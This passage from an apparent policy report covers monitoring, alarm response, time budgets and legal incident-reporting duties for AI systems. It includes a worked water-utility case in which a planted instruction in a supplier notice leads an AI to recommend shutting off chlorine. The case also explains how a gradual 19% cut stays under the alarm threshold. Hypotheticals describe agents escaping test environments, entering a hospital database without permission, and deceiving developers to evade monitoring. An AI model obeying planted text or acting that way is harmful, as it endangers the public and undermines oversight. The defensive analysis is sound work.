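NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (2024), a general guide for organisations of any size, covers similar material from a manager's perspective. It divides cybersecurity work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. "Detect" includes monitoring the physical environment, outside service providers, people's use of technology, and hardware and software. This list covers physical, infrastructure and cyber threats to an AI system, and the framework explicitly applies to AI.

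The framework also describes what should happen after an anomaly appears. Staff combine information from several sources, estimate the impact and declare an incident if the event meets criteria set beforehand. They then rank the incident, pass it to someone more senior if necessary and contain it. During recovery, they check backups before using them, check the restored system and declare recovery complete only when it meets set criteria.

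NIST wants organisations to work on all six functions at once, rather than in the order listed, and to keep the means of response and recovery ready at all times. If an operator buys a monitor this year and leaves the response plan until next year, nobody will have the authority to act on its alarms in the meantime.

NIST deliberately leaves the methods to each organisation, so its cybersecurity framework contains no thresholds or deadlines for an AI system. Faults that aren't cyber incidents can also be missed. If an ageing sensor drifts, or a model becomes less accurate because its inputs have changed, the security team may decide that no cyber incident has occurred, while the engineers assume that the security team is monitoring the AI. The plan therefore has to specify who handles a fault with an unknown cause.

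### Advice for industrial operators

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Australia's cyber security centre and seven partner agencies published joint advice on adding AI to operational technology, the computers that control physical processes in places such as dams and factories. According to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), operators should:

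- list every AI component and everything that relies on it, and log the inputs and outputs;
- set limits for safe behaviour, and thresholds at which a non-AI system takes over;
- keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control;
- add AI failures, and ways to bypass the AI, to existing safety and incident plans;
- train staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as a second sensor or their own senses;
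- require suppliers to disclose signs that their AI can give improper advice, and to let the operator switch AI features off under agreed conditions.

The advice is stricter where AI controls a process directly, because a problem can grow before an operator notices it. CISA wants operators to limit such control unless a person is involved. It adds that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

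In one of CISA's examples, an AI system predicts when equipment will need maintenance. A second program flags outliers in the predictions using statistical process control, the method behind Shewhart's control charts. In a related example, the goal is to predict a generator's failure 30 days ahead, which gives staff time to inspect the machine before deciding what to do. These methods will not transfer easily to an agent that can do damage within minutes.

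All of this is voluntary, and CISA lets operators set most of the numbers. Darktrace, Nozomi Networks and other companies that sell security monitoring contributed to the document, and they stand to gain from advice to monitor more. But no vendor of AI monitoring gains from the document's advice that operators consider whether an established technology would meet their needs before they turn to AI.

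More specific guidance may follow. At NIST's workshops on deployed AI, participants asked for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction, and Rao and colleagues found no trusted standards for monitoring methods. They propose six categories of monitoring:

| Category | Question for the operator |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? |
| Operational | Does the service stay available? |
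| Human factors | Do people get clear, high-quality results from it? |
| Security | Can attackers manipulate or misuse it? |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? |
| Large-scale impacts | How does it affect society? |

An operator can use the categories to decide where to look, but not when to act. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, April 2026) outlines a NIST profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, which would adapt NIST's general AI risk framework to that field. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists energy, water and transport among the sectors. NIST intends the profile to direct operators to specific practices and help them explain their requirements to developers and suppliers.

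### From an alarm to a decision

An operator has more choices than ignoring an alarm or shutting the system down. It can log the event, reduce the system's permissions, require a person's approval for each action, switch to a fallback mode or stop the system. Stronger responses prevent more harm when the alarm is correct, but they also cost more when it is false. If $p$ is the chance that the alarm is correct, $h$ the harm that a response would then prevent and $c$ the cost of the response, including any harm it causes, then

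$$\text{expected benefit} = p\,h - c$$

With invented values, where unchecked harm would amount to 100 units, the best response changes with $p$ like this:

| Response | Harm prevented if the alarm is correct | Cost of the response | Best choice when $p$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | 0 | 0 | below 5% |
| Reduce permissions | 40 | 2 | 5–20% |
| Require approval | 60 | 6 | 20–40% |
| Switch to fallback mode | 90 | 18 | 40–80% |
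| Stop | 100 | 26 | above 80% |

If a monitor has a precision of 25%, close to that of the agent monitor in the first worked example, requiring approval has an expected benefit of $0.25 \times 60 - 6 = 9$ units, and stopping the system has one of $25 - 26 = -1$. An alarm that is wrong three times out of four can therefore still be useful if the response is mild.

The right response to an alarm also depends on how severe the harm could be. If the possible harm is ten times as large and the costs stay the same, every boundary in the last column falls to a tenth of its value, and the same alarm, with a 25% chance of being correct, justifies stopping the system. The person on duty therefore needs separate estimates of how likely the alarm is to be correct and how bad the harm could be. Nobody will know these values precisely, but a team that debates them in advance is likely to choose better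 than one that starts during an alarm.

Each alarm needs an owner, a named role filled on every shift, with the authority to order the response. It also needs a deadline, such as ten minutes, after which the system automatically takes the next stronger step if the owner has not answered. Without this default, an unanswered alarm has the same effect as a decision to continue.

The last step is a recovery test, which the system must pass before it gets its permissions back. A good test recreates, in a safe environment, the situation that caused the alarm and checks whether the system now behaves properly. The absence of further alarms is a poor test, because a system with reduced permissions has fewer chances to trigger one.

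### The time budget

A plan can have the right responses and still be too slow. Let $W$ be the time from the start of a fault to the harm. The plan works only if

$$W > t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}}$$

where the decision time includes delivering the alarm to its owner. The lead time is $W - t_{\text{detect}}$, so it must be longer than the decision and the action together. A faster detector helps only if it saves enough time to matter. If the harm comes after an hour and the decision takes four, then even instant detection is too late.

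A plan that is fast enough on average can still fail often. Suppose each of the three stages usually takes 10 minutes but has a one-in-ten chance of taking 40, and the harm comes after 45 minutes. The plan usually finishes in 30 minutes, but a single slow stage raises the total to 60. The plan therefore fails whenever at least one stage is slow, which has a probability of $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27%. Automating the decision so that it is almost instant reduces this only to 19%, because either of the other two stages can still be slow.

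That calculation treats the delays as independent, but they may occur together, for instance on a weekend, when fewer people are on duty to notice, decide and act. An operator should measure how long the plan takes under those conditions.

### One plan for a water utility

Imagine a water utility that uses an AI system in the cloud. The AI reads sensor data and suppliers' notices, and recommends chlorine doses and pumping schedules. An operator in the control room decides whether to follow each recommendation. All the figures in this plan are illustrative, and a real utility would have to derive its own:

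| | Sensor fault | Cloud outage | Compromised instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | A chlorine sensor reads too low, so the AI recommends too much chlorine | The AI becomes unreachable | Text planted in a supplier's notice leads the AI to recommend switching off the chlorine pump |
| Signal | Gap between this sensor and an independent one | Missing status messages, normally one a minute | A recommendation to stop or sharply change the dose |
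| Threshold | 0.3 mg per litre for 15 minutes | Three missing in a row | Any stop, or a change of more than 20% |
| Time from onset to harm | 10 hours | 2 hours | 10 minutes, if the operator complies at once |
| Detection time | 3 h 15 min | 3 min | Practically none |
| Lead time | 6 h 45 min | 1 h 57 min | 10 min |
| Decision and action | 1 h 30 min | 10 min, automatic | 40 min |
| Time to spare | 5 h 15 min | 1 h 47 min | −30 min |
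| Fallback | Fixed chlorine dose, with samples taken by hand | Stored pumping schedule on local controllers | Last approved dose; the AI loses access to outside documents |
| Owner | Water-quality engineer on duty | Control-room shift leader | Shift leader, with a security specialist on call |
| Recovery test | The repaired sensor matches hand samples for a day | The AI's advice is sensible for four hours before anyone uses it | The AI gives safe advice when staff replay the notice in a test environment |

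In the first case, the sensor's error grows by 0.1 mg per litre every hour. The AI keeps the reading at the target of 1.0, so the true level rises by the same amount and reaches the utility's limit of 2.0 after ten hours. The faulty sensor's reading looks normal throughout, and only the independent sensor shows the rise.

The utility has over five hours to spare, so it doesn't need a more sensitive alarm. It could even raise the threshold to 0.5 mg per litre, which would reduce false alarms from ordinary disagreement between the two sensors. Detection would take two hours longer, but that would still leave more than three hours.

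The program that counts missing status messages must run at the utility. If it ran in the same cloud as the AI, an outage there would stop both.

For the compromised instruction, the time budget is negative, and no realistic improvement in staffing would fix that. The utility needs a different design. In that design, its software holds any recommendation that crosses the threshold, and the chlorine pump continues at the last approved dose until someone has checked the reason for the recommendation. Waiting then causes no harm, so the 40 minutes no longer matter. The hold does not depend on the software recognising the planted text, because the software examines only what the AI recommends.

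But an attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it. If the AI recommends a 19% cut on each of three days, no single change triggers the hold, yet the dose falls to $0.81^3$, or 53%, of its original value. The utility also needs a fixed minimum dose that no recommendation can override.

### More questions than people can answer

Holding actions for approval works until too many are waiting at once. If 300 vehicles request help at the same time and each of 30 staff takes one minute per answer, the last vehicle waits $300 / 30 = 10$ minutes. Answering all 300 vehicles within two minutes would require 150 staff, most of whom would be idle on a normal day.

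The process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals, faced this problem decades ago. Under ISA-18.2, an American standard for managing alarms in those industries, about one alarm per operator every ten minutes is acceptable, and about two is the most an operator can manage over long periods. More than ten in ten minutes is an alarm flood. The 30 staff in the example would each handle ten requests in ten minutes, which is right at that threshold.

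The comparison is imperfect because some alerts take more work than others. A refinery alarm may require an operator to diagnose a fault, while a remote worker may need only to confirm that a junction is clear. Alerts about AI agents are often harder to investigate than either. If each takes an hour, one analyst can close eight in an eight-hour shift, but a rate of one every ten minutes would produce 48. An organization running AI systems should therefore measure how long its own alerts take to investigate before it adopts another industry's alert rate.

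False alarms use up the same capacity. CISA lists alarm errors among the risks of AI in industrial plants because they distract operators and may lead them to make further mistakes. In its generator example, erroneous alarms must be rare and come with context.

When the wait for a person's answer is long, the system should follow a cautious default instead of asking. Suppose the default is wrong once in 200 cases and each error does 100 units of harm, an average of 0.5 units per case. A person gives the right answer, but each minute of waiting does 0.1 units of harm, so asking is better only if the wait is under five minutes. In the example with 300 vehicles, half would wait longer than that, so half should follow the default. The rule for when to ask should depend on the length of the queue, and Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout apparently had no such rule.

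This reasoning changes if a wrong default could kill someone. If that harm is set at 10,000 units, asking is worthwhile for waits of up to 500 minutes, but a vehicle cannot stand in a junction for that long. The default then has to be something safer than proceeding, such as pulling over where possible.

When all 300 vehicles send requests for the same reason, a single decision for the whole area can replace separate answers to each request, as with Waymo's regional blackout notice. However, a mistake in that decision would affect every vehicle.

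### When the shutdown does the damage

Critics of automatic shutdown argue that it can be more dangerous than the fault that triggers it. A self-driving car that stops in front of a fire station blocks the fire engines, and a chlorine pump that stops on a false alarm lets untreated water reach customers. CISA warns that alarm errors could cause unnecessary downtime or even safety incidents.

The objection holds for shutdowns that stop everything. In the water utility, however, the AI and the chlorine pump are separate, so the plan removes the AI's influence while the pump continues at a known dose. A plan to stop the system has to specify what stops and what keeps running. Some systems have no safe way to stop. A drone cannot switch off in the air, so its fallback has to be a landing it can carry out with the sensors that are still trusted.

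Automatic responses also give attackers a new target. If suspicious text makes an AI system switch to its fallback mode, anyone who can send such text can force the switch, perhaps when the fallback is weakest. Limiting automatic switching would reduce this risk but delay the response to a real attack. Which danger is greater depends on how good the fallback is, because an attacker gains little by forcing a switch that customers barely notice.

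Manual fallbacks tend to get worse with time. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. A water utility whose operators set the chlorine dose themselves for 20 years has a good fallback in the first year after AI takes over the task. Ten years later, the written plan will look the same, but many of those operators will have retired.

### Testing the plan

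Regular exercises would reveal this decline, and NIST recommends learning from exercises, including joint ones with suppliers. For a cloud-based AI system, the cloud provider has to take part, because the operator alone cannot find out how quickly the provider would answer a call or restore the service.

CISA held two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents in 2024, in which government and industry participants talked through a simulated attack. It used the lessons in a playbook for sharing information. Such exercises can reveal that two organisations don't know whom to call, but because nobody switches anything off, they can't test whether a fallback mode works.

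There is little evidence that complete plans reduce harm from AI failures. The closest test in the research on agents is the experiment by Kumar and colleagues. Intervening after alarms brought a modest net gain, but the supervisor was another AI model and the tasks came from a benchmark. OpenAI replayed earlier misbehaviour to test whether its safeguards caught it, but did not report how long people took to decide what to do. ISACA's poll suggests that few organisations regularly test a documented shutdown process for AI.

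A more informative drill would introduce a harmless fault, preferably at night, without telling the staff on duty. It would record when the monitor raised the alarm, when the person responsible for it saw the alarm, when the fallback mode took over and when the system passed its recovery test. The utility could add a false offset to a copy of the sensor data while the real pump keeps its normal dose.

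Successful drills give only limited evidence that a plan is reliable. If ten independent drills all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, with 95% confidence. After 30 successes without a failure, the upper limit is about 10%. A failed drill is more immediately useful, because the recorded times show which stage was too slow.

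## Legal duties to warn and report

A resilience plan mainly covers what one organisation does for itself. But the people who could still prevent harm may work elsewhere, perhaps at another company that runs the same model, or at one whose system an agent has just entered. The law partly determines whether they hear about the problem in time.

Most legal duties to warn or report begin only after an incident. A warning is about harm that may come, whereas an incident report describes harm that has already happened. Suppose a developer discovers that its agents can escape from a widely used test environment. Telling other developers who use the environment is a warning, because they can close the gap before any agent gets out. If an agent escapes and deletes a database, and the developer tells a regulator two weeks later, that is an incident report. It can still warn others, but only if the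 regulator passes it on quickly.

### The EU's "early warning"

*Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, is the EU's cybersecurity law for sectors such as energy, health care and cloud computing. It requires companies in these sectors to send an "early warning" to a national authority or response team within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. Despite its name, this warning follows an incident. An incident is an event that compromises data or services, such as an intruder reading confidential files. It is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss for the company, or considerable damage to others. The duty can therefore begin while much of the harm is still preventable, and the notice may reach other companies before the same attack does.

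According to the *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110*, the first notice should contain only the information needed to tell the response team about the incident and to let the company ask for help. The response team should reply within 24 hours where possible, with advice on limiting the damage if the company wants it. The team can also inform other affected EU countries and, after consulting the company, the public.

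NIS2 also requires a company to tell its customers, without undue delay, what they can do about a significant cyber threat that could affect them, even if no incident has occurred. Reporting a near miss, an event that could have compromised a system but didn't, is voluntary.

### Who must report, and how fast

The EU AI Act contains two further reporting duties. One requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report a "serious incident". The law firm Freshfields describes this as an incident or malfunction that leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

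The other duty falls on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Act sets no deadline in days for them, but the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, does.

Two American states, California and New York, regulate developers of "frontier models", which are trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of California's law. New York's RAISE Act took its present form through an amendment introduced as the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

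| Rule | Who reports what | To whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Medium-sized and large companies in listed sectors, and some smaller ones: significant incidents | National response team or authority; also customers, where appropriate | Early warning within 24 hours; fuller notification within 72 hours; final report within a month of that notification | 18 October 2024, through national laws |
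| AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers: serious incidents | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems; 2 August 2028 for those in products |
| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers: serious incidents | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | 2 August 2025 |
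| SB 53 | Frontier developers: critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Frontier developers: critical safety incidents | New office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2027 |

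The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. They were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 and to systems in products a year later. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope (2026), a trade association. The amendment did not change the date for the duty on general-purpose models.

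The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale under a written plan. The amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for this plan. That leaves providers of stand-alone systems three months to use the guidance and template before the rules apply. Under the Omnibus, some incident reports also go to the AI Office instead of a national authority, mainly when the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it.

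Rules on preserving evidence could complicate a quick repair. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. An operator can still disconnect a dangerous system, but its engineers should save a copy before they retrain or overwrite it. A provider may send an incomplete report to meet the reporting deadline and add the rest later.

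### When the clock starts

When a report is due depends on both the number of days allowed and the event that starts the count. Under NIS2, the count starts when the entity becomes aware of the incident, and in California it starts when the developer discovers the incident. In New York, the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or, if earlier, when it learns enough facts to form a "reasonable belief" that one has. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) treats this standard as one of the main differences between the two state laws.

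Suppose staff find alarming logs on 1 March 2027 and confirm a critical safety incident on 11 March. If the logs already justified a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, the New York report is due on 4 March. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on 11 March, so its report would be due on 26 March. The deadlines would then be 22 days apart, although the two laws' reporting periods differ by only 12 days.

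None of these reporting deadlines starts to run while the evidence is in a log that nobody has read. Much of the 84-day delay in the Medicare case may have passed before OpenAI knew of the access, and a shorter deadline would not have affected that part. A developer that monitors carefully also faces its deadline sooner than one that doesn't, so reporting deadlines work poorly without a duty to monitor.

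### An agent in somebody else's system

In a hypothetical case set in March 2027, a large American developer's coding agent enters a European hospital group's database without permission. It reads patient files, changes nothing and leaves. The developer discovers the intrusion in its logs three weeks later, but the hospitals still haven't noticed it.

In California and New York, the developer would probably have nothing to report. Both laws define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

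- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Reading patient files falls far short of that. The last definition could apply if the agent had also hidden its actions from the developer's monitors, unless this happened in a test designed to provoke such deception. The developer would make the initial judgement about whether the risk had risen enough for the definition to apply. If it had, the developer would have to report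 the incident within 15 days of discovering it in California, and within 72 hours of determining or reasonably believing that it had occurred in New York.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems would not yet apply in March 2027, and they might never cover a general coding agent. The reporting duty for general-purpose models could apply if the agent ran on a model with systemic risk. A developer that had signed the code would then have to decide whether the entry was a serious cybersecurity breach. The sensitivity of the files suggests that it was, although the lack of visible damage is evidence against this. If the developer concluded that the breach was serious, it would have to report it within five days of learning that its model was involved.

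The hospital group would have the clearest duty under NIS2. The agent compromised the confidentiality of medical records, and their exposure could cause patients considerable harm, so the incident is probably significant. But the hospital group's 24-hour reporting period starts only when it becomes aware of the entry, and it doesn't know about it. The developer knows, but none of these five rules requires it to tell the hospital group. NIS2 requires companies to inform the recipients of their own services, and the hospital group isn't the developer's customer. Data-protection law or a contract might create a separate duty.

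The developer could still tell the hospital group directly. It could also contact a European response team, since NIS2 lets organisations outside its scope voluntarily report significant incidents, threats and near misses. A voluntary report places no extra obligations on the sender, apart from any that arise from a criminal investigation. To make disclosure compulsory in such cases, lawmakers would have to make the unauthorised entry itself trigger the duty, because the damage may be invisible or come much later.

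### Voluntary channels

Developers have their own channel through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement does not show how often developers use the channel or how quickly a warning gets through.

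The Hugging Face breach is better evidence of how information spreads. Hugging Face's public notice alerted OpenAI before either company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. A private channel between developers might not have included Hugging Face, because the members of such a channel mostly build models and don't host them for others.

Many industries also have information-sharing centres, where organisations exchange details of attacks. One in the United States serves state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and California now pays for its public bodies to join, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A city water utility that detected a planted instruction in a supplier's notice could use the centre to warn the supplier's other customers. But Cal OES doesn't report how many members have exchanged warnings about AI, so there is no evidence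 yet that the centre works for this purpose.

On 25 September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a wider dialogue whose next exchange is due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). By early October, neither government had publicly reported using the channel. It could help if an AI agent from one country entered the other's power grid, because the victim might otherwise mistake an accident for a deliberate attack. To use it this way, officials would need a contact who answers at night and agreement on which incidents are serious enough to report.

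### Should more organisations hear more?

Supporters of wider sharing argue that organizations can prepare only for dangers they know about. If ten hospitals use the same AI system and one discovers a way it can be manipulated, a prompt warning could protect the other nine. The EU's lawmakers took this view in NIS2, which directs member states to let companies exchange information about threats, near misses and alerts, partly to limit how far an attack can spread. California's legislature likewise called timely reporting "essential" to keeping public authorities informed of emerging risks.

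The objection that warnings expose weaknesses is most serious before a fix exists, when attackers can learn what to do from a detailed warning. Companies also want to protect trade secrets, as Waymo did when it withheld its stoppage figures. California and New York responded by exempting incident reports from public-records requests. Officials may forward the reports to other parts of government, but the public will see only anonymised annual summaries, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. Many of the warnings could be a year old when the summaries are published. A faster compromise would be to publish each weakness and its fix as soon as the fix is available, without naming the victim.

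Companies may also fear that a report will be used against them in court. Under NIS2, notifying an authority does not by itself increase a company's liability. The New York amendment gives private parties no right to sue over violations of the Act, though it leaves their rights under other laws intact. METR has a similar concern about voluntary disclosure. It worries that candid publication might discourage developers from inviting investigators.

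Requiring companies to report minor anomalies can overwhelm the team that reads the reports. Suppose 1,000 companies each report 20 minor anomalies a month, and a response team can read only 10,000 of those 20,000 reports. If 20 of the reports matter and the team picks which to read at random, it misses about ten. Writing reports also takes time from the people handling the incident, which member states should prevent, according to the preamble to NIS2.

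The AI Act avoids such a flood of reports by setting a high threshold. The European Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), notes that the Act requires reports only for serious incidents. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the draft also limits duplicate reporting. In sectors with equivalent duties, such as those under NIS2, companies would use the AI Act's procedure for high-risk systems only to report violations of fundamental rights. But requiring reports only for serious incidents leaves out near misses, which are often the most useful warnings because the harm hasn't happened yet. Voluntary reporting could fill part of this gap if companies trusted that it would not hurt them.

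### Enforcement so far

Regulators had little to enforce by early October 2026. The RAISE Act and the AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems had not yet taken effect. The AI Act's reporting duty for providers of general-purpose models had applied for 14 months, but the Commission could fine them only from August 2026. NIS2 depends on national laws, which many EU countries passed late.

SB 53 had been in force for nine months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation (CalMatters, 2025). California had set up a portal where developers and the public can submit reports confidentially. No regulator appears to have announced a fine for a late or missing AI incident report under any of these laws. Because the reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether developers are complying, few incidents meet the definition, or officials are still investigating.

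New York's maximum fine for failing to report will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million face these fines, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report. For a company just above that threshold, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue.
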